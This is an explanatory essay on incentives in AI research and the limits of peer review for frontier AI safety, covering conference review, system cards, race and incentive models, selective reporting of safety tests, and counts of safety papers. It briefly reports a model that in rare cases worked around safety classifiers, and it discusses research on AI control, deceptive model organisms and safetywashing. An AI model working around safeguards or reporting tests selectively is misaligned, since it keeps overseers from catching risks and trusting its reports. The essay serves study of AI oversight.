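# Incentives in AI research and whether peer review can check the safety of frontier work

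## How AI research is reviewed and released

In peer review, a journal or conference asks independent experts to assess a manuscript before accepting it. This is the usual check on academic research in artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems, however, come from companies, which test their own models for danger, publish the results themselves and decide when to release the models. Whether peer review could check the safety of those systems depends a good deal on what reviewers can see and when.

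### Who does AI research

Universities write most AI papers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%. Industry, however, built 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025, and academia built one. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the list of models, chooses them by hand for reasons such as a technical advance or a high citation count. The list is therefore not a census, but borderline choices do not explain a gap of 87 to one.

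University researchers advance by publishing, since papers at respected venues and the citations they attract count towards a doctorate, a post or the next grant. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on products and revenue and have to stay ahead of rivals. Their staff often publish, but the companies don't need an accepted paper to sell a model. Nonprofits depend on their funders and government institutes on their ministers, and both tend to seek influence on policy or on developers' practice. Capability research, which mainly enables AI systems to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply, can benefit both university researchers and companies because the same improvement can lead to a paper and a product.

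Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly cites pressure from rivals in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own.

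### From submission to decision

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at a handful of large conferences. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the biggest by attendance. Its main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 of them, as the organisers reported in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The track had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers.

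NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes the procedure for 2026. Authors submit a single anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, optional appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility (whether someone else can rerun a study from what its authors disclose and get the same result). They may attach code and data in a separate file. Reviewers then bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers use the bids and matching software to assign each paper to people without a declared conflict of interest.

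Each reviewer writes a report and gives scores from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, from 1 to 6 for the paper overall, and from 1 to 5 for their own confidence. A reviewer who picks the middle confidence score, "fairly confident", may not have checked the mathematics and other details carefully.

The area chair summarizes the reports in a meta-review, which tells the authors what might change the outcome. Authors reply to each report in up to 10,000 characters. They may mention new results but cannot revise the paper, and the recommendation is still based on the original submission. Reviewers, authors and the area chair discuss the paper for a week, then the reviewers and area chair continue the discussion without the authors. The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair compares recommendations so that different area chairs apply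 similar standards, and the program chairs make the final decision.

NeurIPS reviews papers on a fixed calendar. In 2026, reviewing began on 29 May, authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July for a first reply, and discussion ended on 10 August. These dates come from the conference's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), written for a track that shares the main track's timetable.

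Other large conferences have a similar workload. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, and its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026). NeurIPS's chairs acknowledge that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people handle a paper, and that there may be hardly any qualified reviewers yet for new topics.

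Journals have no common deadline. Editors first decide whether to send a manuscript out for review. *From the editor's desk* (*Nature Cancer*, 2021) explains that the handling editor then looks for referees whose expertise covers all the manuscript's major aspects. After the referees report, the authors usually answer point by point and revise the manuscript, and the referees may see it again, sometimes more than once, before the editor decides. This process is slower, but it lets an editor require a new experiment before accepting a paper, whereas a NeurIPS reviewer judges the paper as submitted.

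### What reviewers see

A reviewer works from the manuscript. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, and reviewers need not read the supplementary material. Springer Nature's *Our Code Policy*, by contrast, lets reviewers request a study's code whenever they need it to judge the work, and the Nature journals are among those that require authors to submit it for review.

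A referee can use code to find a mistake in an analysis, but repeating the training of a frontier model would also take the developer's data and an enormous amount of computing hardware. Referees do not see the training run, the intermediate versions of the model, or the full records of the safety tests, including every prompt, transcript and failed attempt. Developers rarely show these to anybody. Stanford HAI found that, of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and four with code under an open-source licence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the size of the training data and the length of training for several of their largest models.

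Reviewers can judge whether the tests in a paper support its conclusion, but they cannot tell from the manuscript alone whether the authors ran other tests and left them out.

### The order of events at a frontier developer

A frontier developer usually trains a model, lets its own staff use it, and then releases it with a system card, the developer's own report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A preprint, which is a paper made public before or without peer review, may follow. A journal article only sometimes comes after that. For example, a paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 went through journal review after the model's release.

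Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a timeline for one model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was concerned enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its makers intend) before widespread internal use. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, withheld the model from general release, and gave access to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

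The card was published 42 days after internal use began. At NeurIPS the same year, 73 days passed between the first day of reviewing and the end of discussion, with decisions still to come. Faster review would narrow the gap but not close it, because referees need finished results, and some of a frontier developer's results come from a period when its staff are already using the model. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had, in rare cases, worked around safety classifiers, the automatic filters meant to stop harmful use. The company had caught these cases by monitoring internal use, so a referee reading the card would have learned of the risk after the company had already taken it.

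Preprints also weaken peer review's control over publication. NeurIPS accepts submissions that are already public as preprints, so a rejected paper stays out of the proceedings but remains online. Referees can examine a method before a developer adopts it, as when academics publish a technique for monitoring models. But review is seldom finished before a developer decides whether to train, use or release a particular model.

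The developer's own rules, and increasingly the law, apply before that decision. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies included a schedule for testing, typically during training and both before and after deployment, and nine included conditions for halting a deployment. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. METR also quoted California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk but leaves them to set the thresholds.

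### Three questions that "peer review for safety" runs together

People who ask for peer review of AI safety may want to know whether a paper's claim is true, whether publishing it would do harm, or whether the system itself is safe to build or use. The answers can differ for the same piece of work. Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown software flaws may well be true, but publishing the working attacks could help criminals. This is the usual difficulty with dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Answering both questions would still not settle whether to release the model. That depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards hold, and how fast software makers can repair the flaws.

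Conference reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is useful to other researchers. Under NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), they judge a paper's quality by whether it is technically sound and whether the evidence supports its claims. The criteria of significance and originality concern what the community can learn from the paper and build on.

Reviewers who are concerned that a paper could cause harm can flag it for a separate ethics review, and "safety and security" is one of the concerns listed on the form. Ethics reviewers comment on the paper but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality.

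None of the four marks covers the safety of the system. NeurIPS's ethics code does call for safeguards when authors release a model with a high risk of misuse, but reviewers have little besides the authors' description to judge those safeguards by. Good safety evidence may even get lower marks, because NeurIPS expects a paper in its "negative results" category to be surprising. Suppose a careful test shows, as everyone expected, that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon. Whoever decides whether to release the model badly needs that result, but a reviewer would have trouble calling it original. The same test on the next model would be even harder to call original.

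### Safety claims and the checks on them

A safety claim is a statement that a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Claims about thresholds depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, because too little effort gives a reassuring result. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve policies.

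Many such claims appear in system cards. The card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long and covers topics ranging from weapons-related tests to ordinary benchmarks. The developer writes the card and can correct it later. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the executive summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described alignment risk as "low", while the body of the card described it as "very low". An outside referee might have caught the mismatch, though journals also publish such errors.

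A risk report has a wider scope. It is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, covering stated threats as of a stated date. Anthropic's first report under its current policy, from February 2026, focuses on a few catastrophic risks, and the company expects to publish a new one every three to six months. It may redact a report to protect details such as its training methods. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, welcomed the added transparency but observed that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

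A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's policy recommends something close to this, that frontier developers make "a strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The argument can rest largely on the model's limits if the model is weak, but for a stronger model the developer would probably have to add evidence from monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and tests of its tendency to deceive.

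An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Anthropic gave several outside groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview, and they tested it for risks including cyberattack ability and loss of human control. Some external evaluators are embedded, meaning their staff work inside the developer and have access close to an employee's.

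An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. In a financial audit, for instance, an accounting firm checks a company's books against accounting rules. An auditor of a frontier developer would check whether the company ran the tests its policy prescribes and reported them faithfully, which nobody can find out by testing the model. The auditor would also need a standard, and there is no settled one yet. Anthropic itself says that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

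## What theory predicts about research incentives and about reviewers

Nobody can observe the same researchers in the same year under different rewards, and outsiders seldom learn which tests a developer ran but did not report. Economists and modellers of science therefore work out what people would do under stated assumptions. Their models can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how strong it is in AI research.

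### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure creative thinking at all. A bonus for scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills, but attention is limited, so the teacher gives less of it to what the tests miss.

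In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost for it. The employer sees only a noisy signal of effort on task 1 and no signal at all for task 2. The worker gets a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of the signal. The rate that is best for the two of them together is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task, σ² is the noise in the signal, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast the cost of each task rises as the worker does more of it. Most of the argument depends on C₁₂, the amount by which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete for the same hours. In that case, the more the employer values the unmeasured task, the less it should pay for the measured one, and the best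 rate can fall to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which hours on the two tasks are fully interchangeable and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Even a small bonus for the measured task then draws all the worker's effort to it, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. This result assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and so will do some without a bonus.

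Benchmark gains are much like test scores, because a manager or hiring committee can read them soon after training ends. Safety work often aims to prevent something, and it may take years to find out whether it helped. If a company promotes researchers for benchmark gains, or a university department hires them for papers that report such gains, the model predicts that they will spend less time looking for rare failures, even if they all care about safety. The same can happen within safety research, because a score on a standard safety test is easier to reward than a long search for failures nobody has thought of. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses the related worry of "safetywashing", in which an organisation meets formal metrics that do little for actual safety.

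The prediction reverses if C₁₂ is negative. Effort on the measured task then makes the other task easier, so rewarding the measured task raises effort on both. This may be true of some AI research. For example, a tool that helps engineers find out why an AI model fails can improve both its benchmark scores and its safety. The prediction therefore varies across the field, and applying it requires finding out which kinds of work compete for the same people and computing hardware.

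Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A developer with a separate safety team partly follows this advice, though the safety team still competes with other teams for hardware and for a say over the release date.

A fair test of the theoretical model would need a developer that raised its bonuses for benchmark gains while keeping its staff and hardware the same. If unmeasured safety work then held steady or grew, this would be evidence against the model. A low share of safety papers across the field would not show whether the model is right, because it could mean only that few funders pay for safety research.

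### How weak methods spread among honest researchers

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker responds to rewards, but Smaldino and McElreath (2016) showed in *The natural selection of bad science* that methods can get worse even if no researcher responds to them. They simulated 100 labs that never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. Each lab has an effort level from 1 to 100, which represents its rigour. More effort means fewer false positives but slower studies. The simulated journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones.

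At every step, the program picks ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then picks another ten at random and copies the one that has earned the most credit from publications. The new lab inherits its parent's methods with occasional small random changes, much as a student picks up a supervisor's habits.

A careful lab does badly under these rules. Smaldino and McElreath assume that one in ten new hypotheses is true and that labs start out detecting 80% of true effects. A lab with effort 75 wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses and begins a study in about 62% of time steps. A lab with effort 15 wrongly confirms 20% and begins a study in about 76% of time steps, so it publishes about two and a half times as many papers. About 69% of its positive findings are false, against 36% for the careful lab, but a committee that only counts papers will not see this difference.

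In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, labs' effort collapsed. They then let labs repeat each other's studies and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of a new paper. Effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless labs escaped detection by luck and ended up with the best records.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the program from its written description and found a coding error in the original. With the error fixed, the main conclusion still held, but the simulated labs at first did almost nothing but replications, which were easy to publish, and did them carelessly too. Kohrt and colleagues doubted that an ordinary code review would have caught the error.

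Some evidence also comes from real research. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, covering the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve despite repeated appeals from statisticians.

Psychology has since improved. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 papers from 2004 to 2024 and found that results had become statistically stronger in every branch of the field. The median sample in social psychology rose from 80–100 people to about 250, according to Bogdan's summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. Psychologists still need publications, so pressure to publish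 does not make decline inevitable. But the rewards also changed. Leading journals used to print weaker results than other journals and now print stronger ones. Smaldino and McElreath predict decline only if nothing counteracts the pressure to publish. A clearer counterexample would be a field that became more rigorous while its committees still counted papers and its journals still refused negative results.

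Better theory may also help. In Stewart and Plotkin's *The natural selection of good science* (2021), labs can put effort into working out which hypotheses are likely to be true, and this effort restores careful methods even without replication. Machine learning has little theory that tells researchers in advance which ideas will work, so it may benefit less than other fields.

AI researchers mostly publish methods that beat earlier ones, and trying many ideas once is quicker than testing one thoroughly. In safety testing, a developer would like to find no danger, so a hasty test tends to miss a danger rather than produce a false discovery. If companies copied the test methods of whichever rival released models fastest, hasty tests would spread as weak methods did in the simulation. This is a guess by analogy, since companies depend on revenue rather than paper counts.

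### When rivals trade caution for speed

Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace has a counterpart in the formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

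A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ describes how much skill matters. If µ is large, cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Two teams that know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own, choose the same safety level s and have an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(2e). If that figure is above 1,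 they choose full safety.

With µ and e both at 1, each team picks a safety level of s = 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.25 for each team. If both had chosen full safety, their chances of winning would not have changed and each could have expected 0.5. Neither team can reach that payoff alone, because a team that chooses full safety while the other does not will probably lose.

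When the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the weaker one no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. That level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the stronger team's advantage, so a leader with a close rival has to cut more than one that is far ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

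| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually means more danger, because a team with four rivals probably won't win anyway and so has less to lose by being careless. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. A newer model is consistent with the general rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more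 firms shifts its resources towards speed.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to each other, which is probably the model's least realistic feature. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capability passes it, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better to slow down. The firms can then hold each other to a safe pace out of self-interest alone. If the risk is intermediate, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

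Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals mostly made matters worse. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* helps explain the disagreement. In their model, states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them and harder when they discover a narrow one. These effects matter for safety reporting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours more disclosure but warns that a developer might start to race if it learned that a competitor had moved more computing power into AI research.

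Modellers also disagree about whether the risk of a shared catastrophe restrains developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms every player whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting, which depends instead on the fear of coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has a reason to pause because pausing lowers the risk. Which model fits better depends on whether one developer's restraint makes everyone safer or only lets a less careful rival finish first.

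Scientists' races to publish offer a partial test. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective quality measures for each protein structure. Researchers finished structures of high scientific promise more than two months faster than those of low promise, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between promise and lower quality was weaker for publicly funded groups whose job was to map many structures and who cared less about publishing first. This suggests that competition lowered quality, and not only the difficulty of the promising proteins. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, at a cost, but a developer that releases a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

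Laboratory evidence on AI races is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had. The effect of falling behind, which the title emphasises, was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

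The race model would be in doubt for frontier developers if companies with a close rival tested their models as long and as thoroughly as companies with a clear lead, or if a company kept to its planned tests after a competitor's surprise release.

### What a reviewer can infer from a passed test

How much a referee learns from reading that a model passed a safety test depends on how often a dangerous model would also pass.

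In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, so the referee starts with a 10% chance that any given model is dangerous. Safe models pass either of two tests 95% of the time. A weak test, with little effort at elicitation, lets through 60% of dangerous models, so 60 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous is then 60 out of 915, or 6.6%. A careful test lets through only 10% of dangerous models, which lowers that chance to 1.2%.

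Suppose that the developer runs three independent weak tests and reports only one that the model passed. A dangerous model fails all three 6.4% of the time, so the developer nearly always has a pass to report. Given that reported pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is 9.4%, almost the same as before the referee read anything.

| What the developer did and reported | Dangerous models that fit (of 100) | Safe models that fit (of 900) | Chance of danger |
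|---|---|---|---|
| Ran one weak test, reported a pass | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Ran one careful test, reported a pass | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Ran three weak tests, reported one pass | 93.6 | 899.9 | 9.4% |
| Ran three weak tests, reported three passes | 21.6 | 771.6 | 2.7% |
| Ran three weak tests, reported one pass and two failures | 28.8 | 6.4 | 82% |

A referee who sees only "passed" cannot tell the top three rows apart. Worse, the third row includes every case in the fifth, so a reassuring sentence in a report can be based on a record that would alarm anyone who read all of it. An auditor with the full record could tell the difference, but one paid by the developer may prefer not to raise problems.

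If the referee thinks the top three rows are equally likely, the chance of danger is 5.9%. A developer that spent months on a careful test gets the same 5.9% as one that picked its best result out of three. As in the teacher example, the referee can measure whether the developer passed the test but not how much care went into it.

Developers have a motive to report selectively. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that they may not want to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. One remedy from ordinary science is the registered report, in which referees approve a study's plan before anyone knows the result, and the journal publishes the study whatever the outcome. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites a study which found that registered reports contain far more negative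 results than the general literature. A developer that named its test in advance could not run several tests and report only the one with the best result.

The calculation follows from the rules of probability, but its inputs may be badly wrong. Real tests of one model are rarely independent, because the same staff often write them and have the same blind spots. If a dangerous model that passes one weak test would pass them all, three passes are no more reassuring than one, and omitting two of them hides nothing. A reported pass with no further detail would be much more credible if there were evidence that developers report every test and that models later found to be dangerous had nearly always failed.

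### Pressures towards care

A company that releases a harmful model can lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, but this threat deters carelessness only if people find out about the harm. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a failed replication wiped out the credit for 100 papers, yet careless labs still outcompeted careful ones because some were never caught. Concern for reputation should work better against faults that thousands of users run into every day than against a rare failure that may not show up until it does serious damage.

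Liability makes a company pay for harm to other people. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses. But liability has two limits that matter most for the largest disasters: a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and a victim has to prove what caused the harm.

Customers want reliable products, and a bank that buys a model will complain if the model invents account balances. Companies can therefore measure and sell some safety work. But *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms may gain more by making their products seem trustworthy than by giving users a way to check them. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect third parties. For example, a model may be reliable enough to satisfy a criminal who uses it to break into a hospital's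 computers.

Many scientists like to publish openly, and a company that wants to hire them has to allow some of it. Outsiders can then find mistakes in the published methods. Publishing is the kind of work that people do without a bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it could help keep effort on safety research when benchmark scores are rewarded. It probably does less for routine safety testing, which few scientists would choose to write up. A company can also let its staff publish a new test method while keeping the transcripts of its own tests private.

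## What counts of papers, people and money show

If rewards steer researchers towards work that is easy to measure or sell, their publications should reflect that. Several groups have checked this by sorting thousands of papers by topic and by the authors' employers. Their counts are a fairly good record of what researchers published but much weaker evidence of their reasons for publishing it.

### What companies and universities publish about safety

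*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

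To find the safety papers, the researchers kept those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "robustness", then had a language model check each one. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model put each into one of eight categories, again from the title and abstract. An institution with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper.

By this count, about one in six company papers was about safety, compared with one in eight university papers. The companies' safety work increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which concerns models before release. Companies gave less attention to bias than they once had, and universities did most of the research on it.

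Strauss and colleagues also searched for words connected with AI in use, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "persuasive". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, all kinds | 438 | 255 | 122 | 167 |
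| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Strauss and colleagues infer that business incentives increasingly shape what the companies study, since a company has little to gain from publishing evidence that its product does harm. The accuracy row fits this well, because customers notice invented facts and companies wrote about them at twice the universities' rate. The behaviour row fits badly, because universities have no chatbot to protect, yet they were hardly more likely than companies to study persuasion or flattery. The medicine and finance rows are hard to interpret because only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety research, and many of the others may simply describe new uses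 for language models.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a narrower definition, counting only technical work on building models that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them by hand, with a language model as a check. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24% about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. One paper dealt with "model organisms", which are models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them. None dealt mainly with risks from several AI systems interacting, or with "control", methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

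Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company would gain from each kind of work in reputation, regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on these measures because it began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. This is an example of negative C₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where effort on one task makes the other easier. Companies have little to gain from model organisms, since building a deceptive model may alarm the public, encourage regulation and give a future plaintiff evidence that the company knew of the danger.

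From this they made predictions that could turn out to be wrong, which few studies in this area do. They predicted that companies' incentives would not shift much towards model organisms, multi-agent safety or "safety by design" (for example, formal proofs of how a system will behave). They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model).

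### How much of the field is about safety

The most recent large count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share of AI safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

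Interpretability was the largest subfield with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. There were 45 papers on multi-agent safety, nine on control and five on model organisms. The count for model organisms agrees with the prediction but is a weak test of it, because most of the papers came from outside the companies, which publish much of their safety work only on their websites. The classifier also put 34 papers in a separate category for scheming and deception, and Delaney and colleagues may have counted some of these as model organisms.

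Most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the established safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a tie, compared with 150 of the 954 that the analysts could retrieve for 2026. Evidently, ordinary machine-learning researchers can now build a publication record on safety.

Safety makes up a smaller share of AI research as a whole than of work at the three conferences. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maintains data on research worldwide, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. That was only about 2% of AI research, even with a very broad definition of AI safety. Safety research had grown by 312%, but AI research as a whole was growing too. ETO's total for AI research includes applied work in thousands of journals where safety seldom comes up, while the three conferences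 attract the people who build and study large models.

Article counts can also be a poor guide to influence. In ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024, Microsoft has 326 articles, IBM 241 and the engineering company Bosch 93. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten companies with the most articles, yet Strauss and colleagues found that each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

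### How a capability gain can count as safety progress

All these counts depend on what people call safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that general capability benchmarks do not.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted mix of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If B<sub>ij</sub> is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w<sub>j</sub> is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

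capability<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> B<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>j</sub>

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%.

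| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists known tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
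| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. A developer can raise its score on these just by training a larger model, and then present the result as a safety advance. One such benchmark is the part of the bias test BBQ whose questions contain enough information to settle the answer. BBQ's makers included this part only for comparison with the ambiguous questions, yet Google DeepMind reported scores on it as a safety metric.

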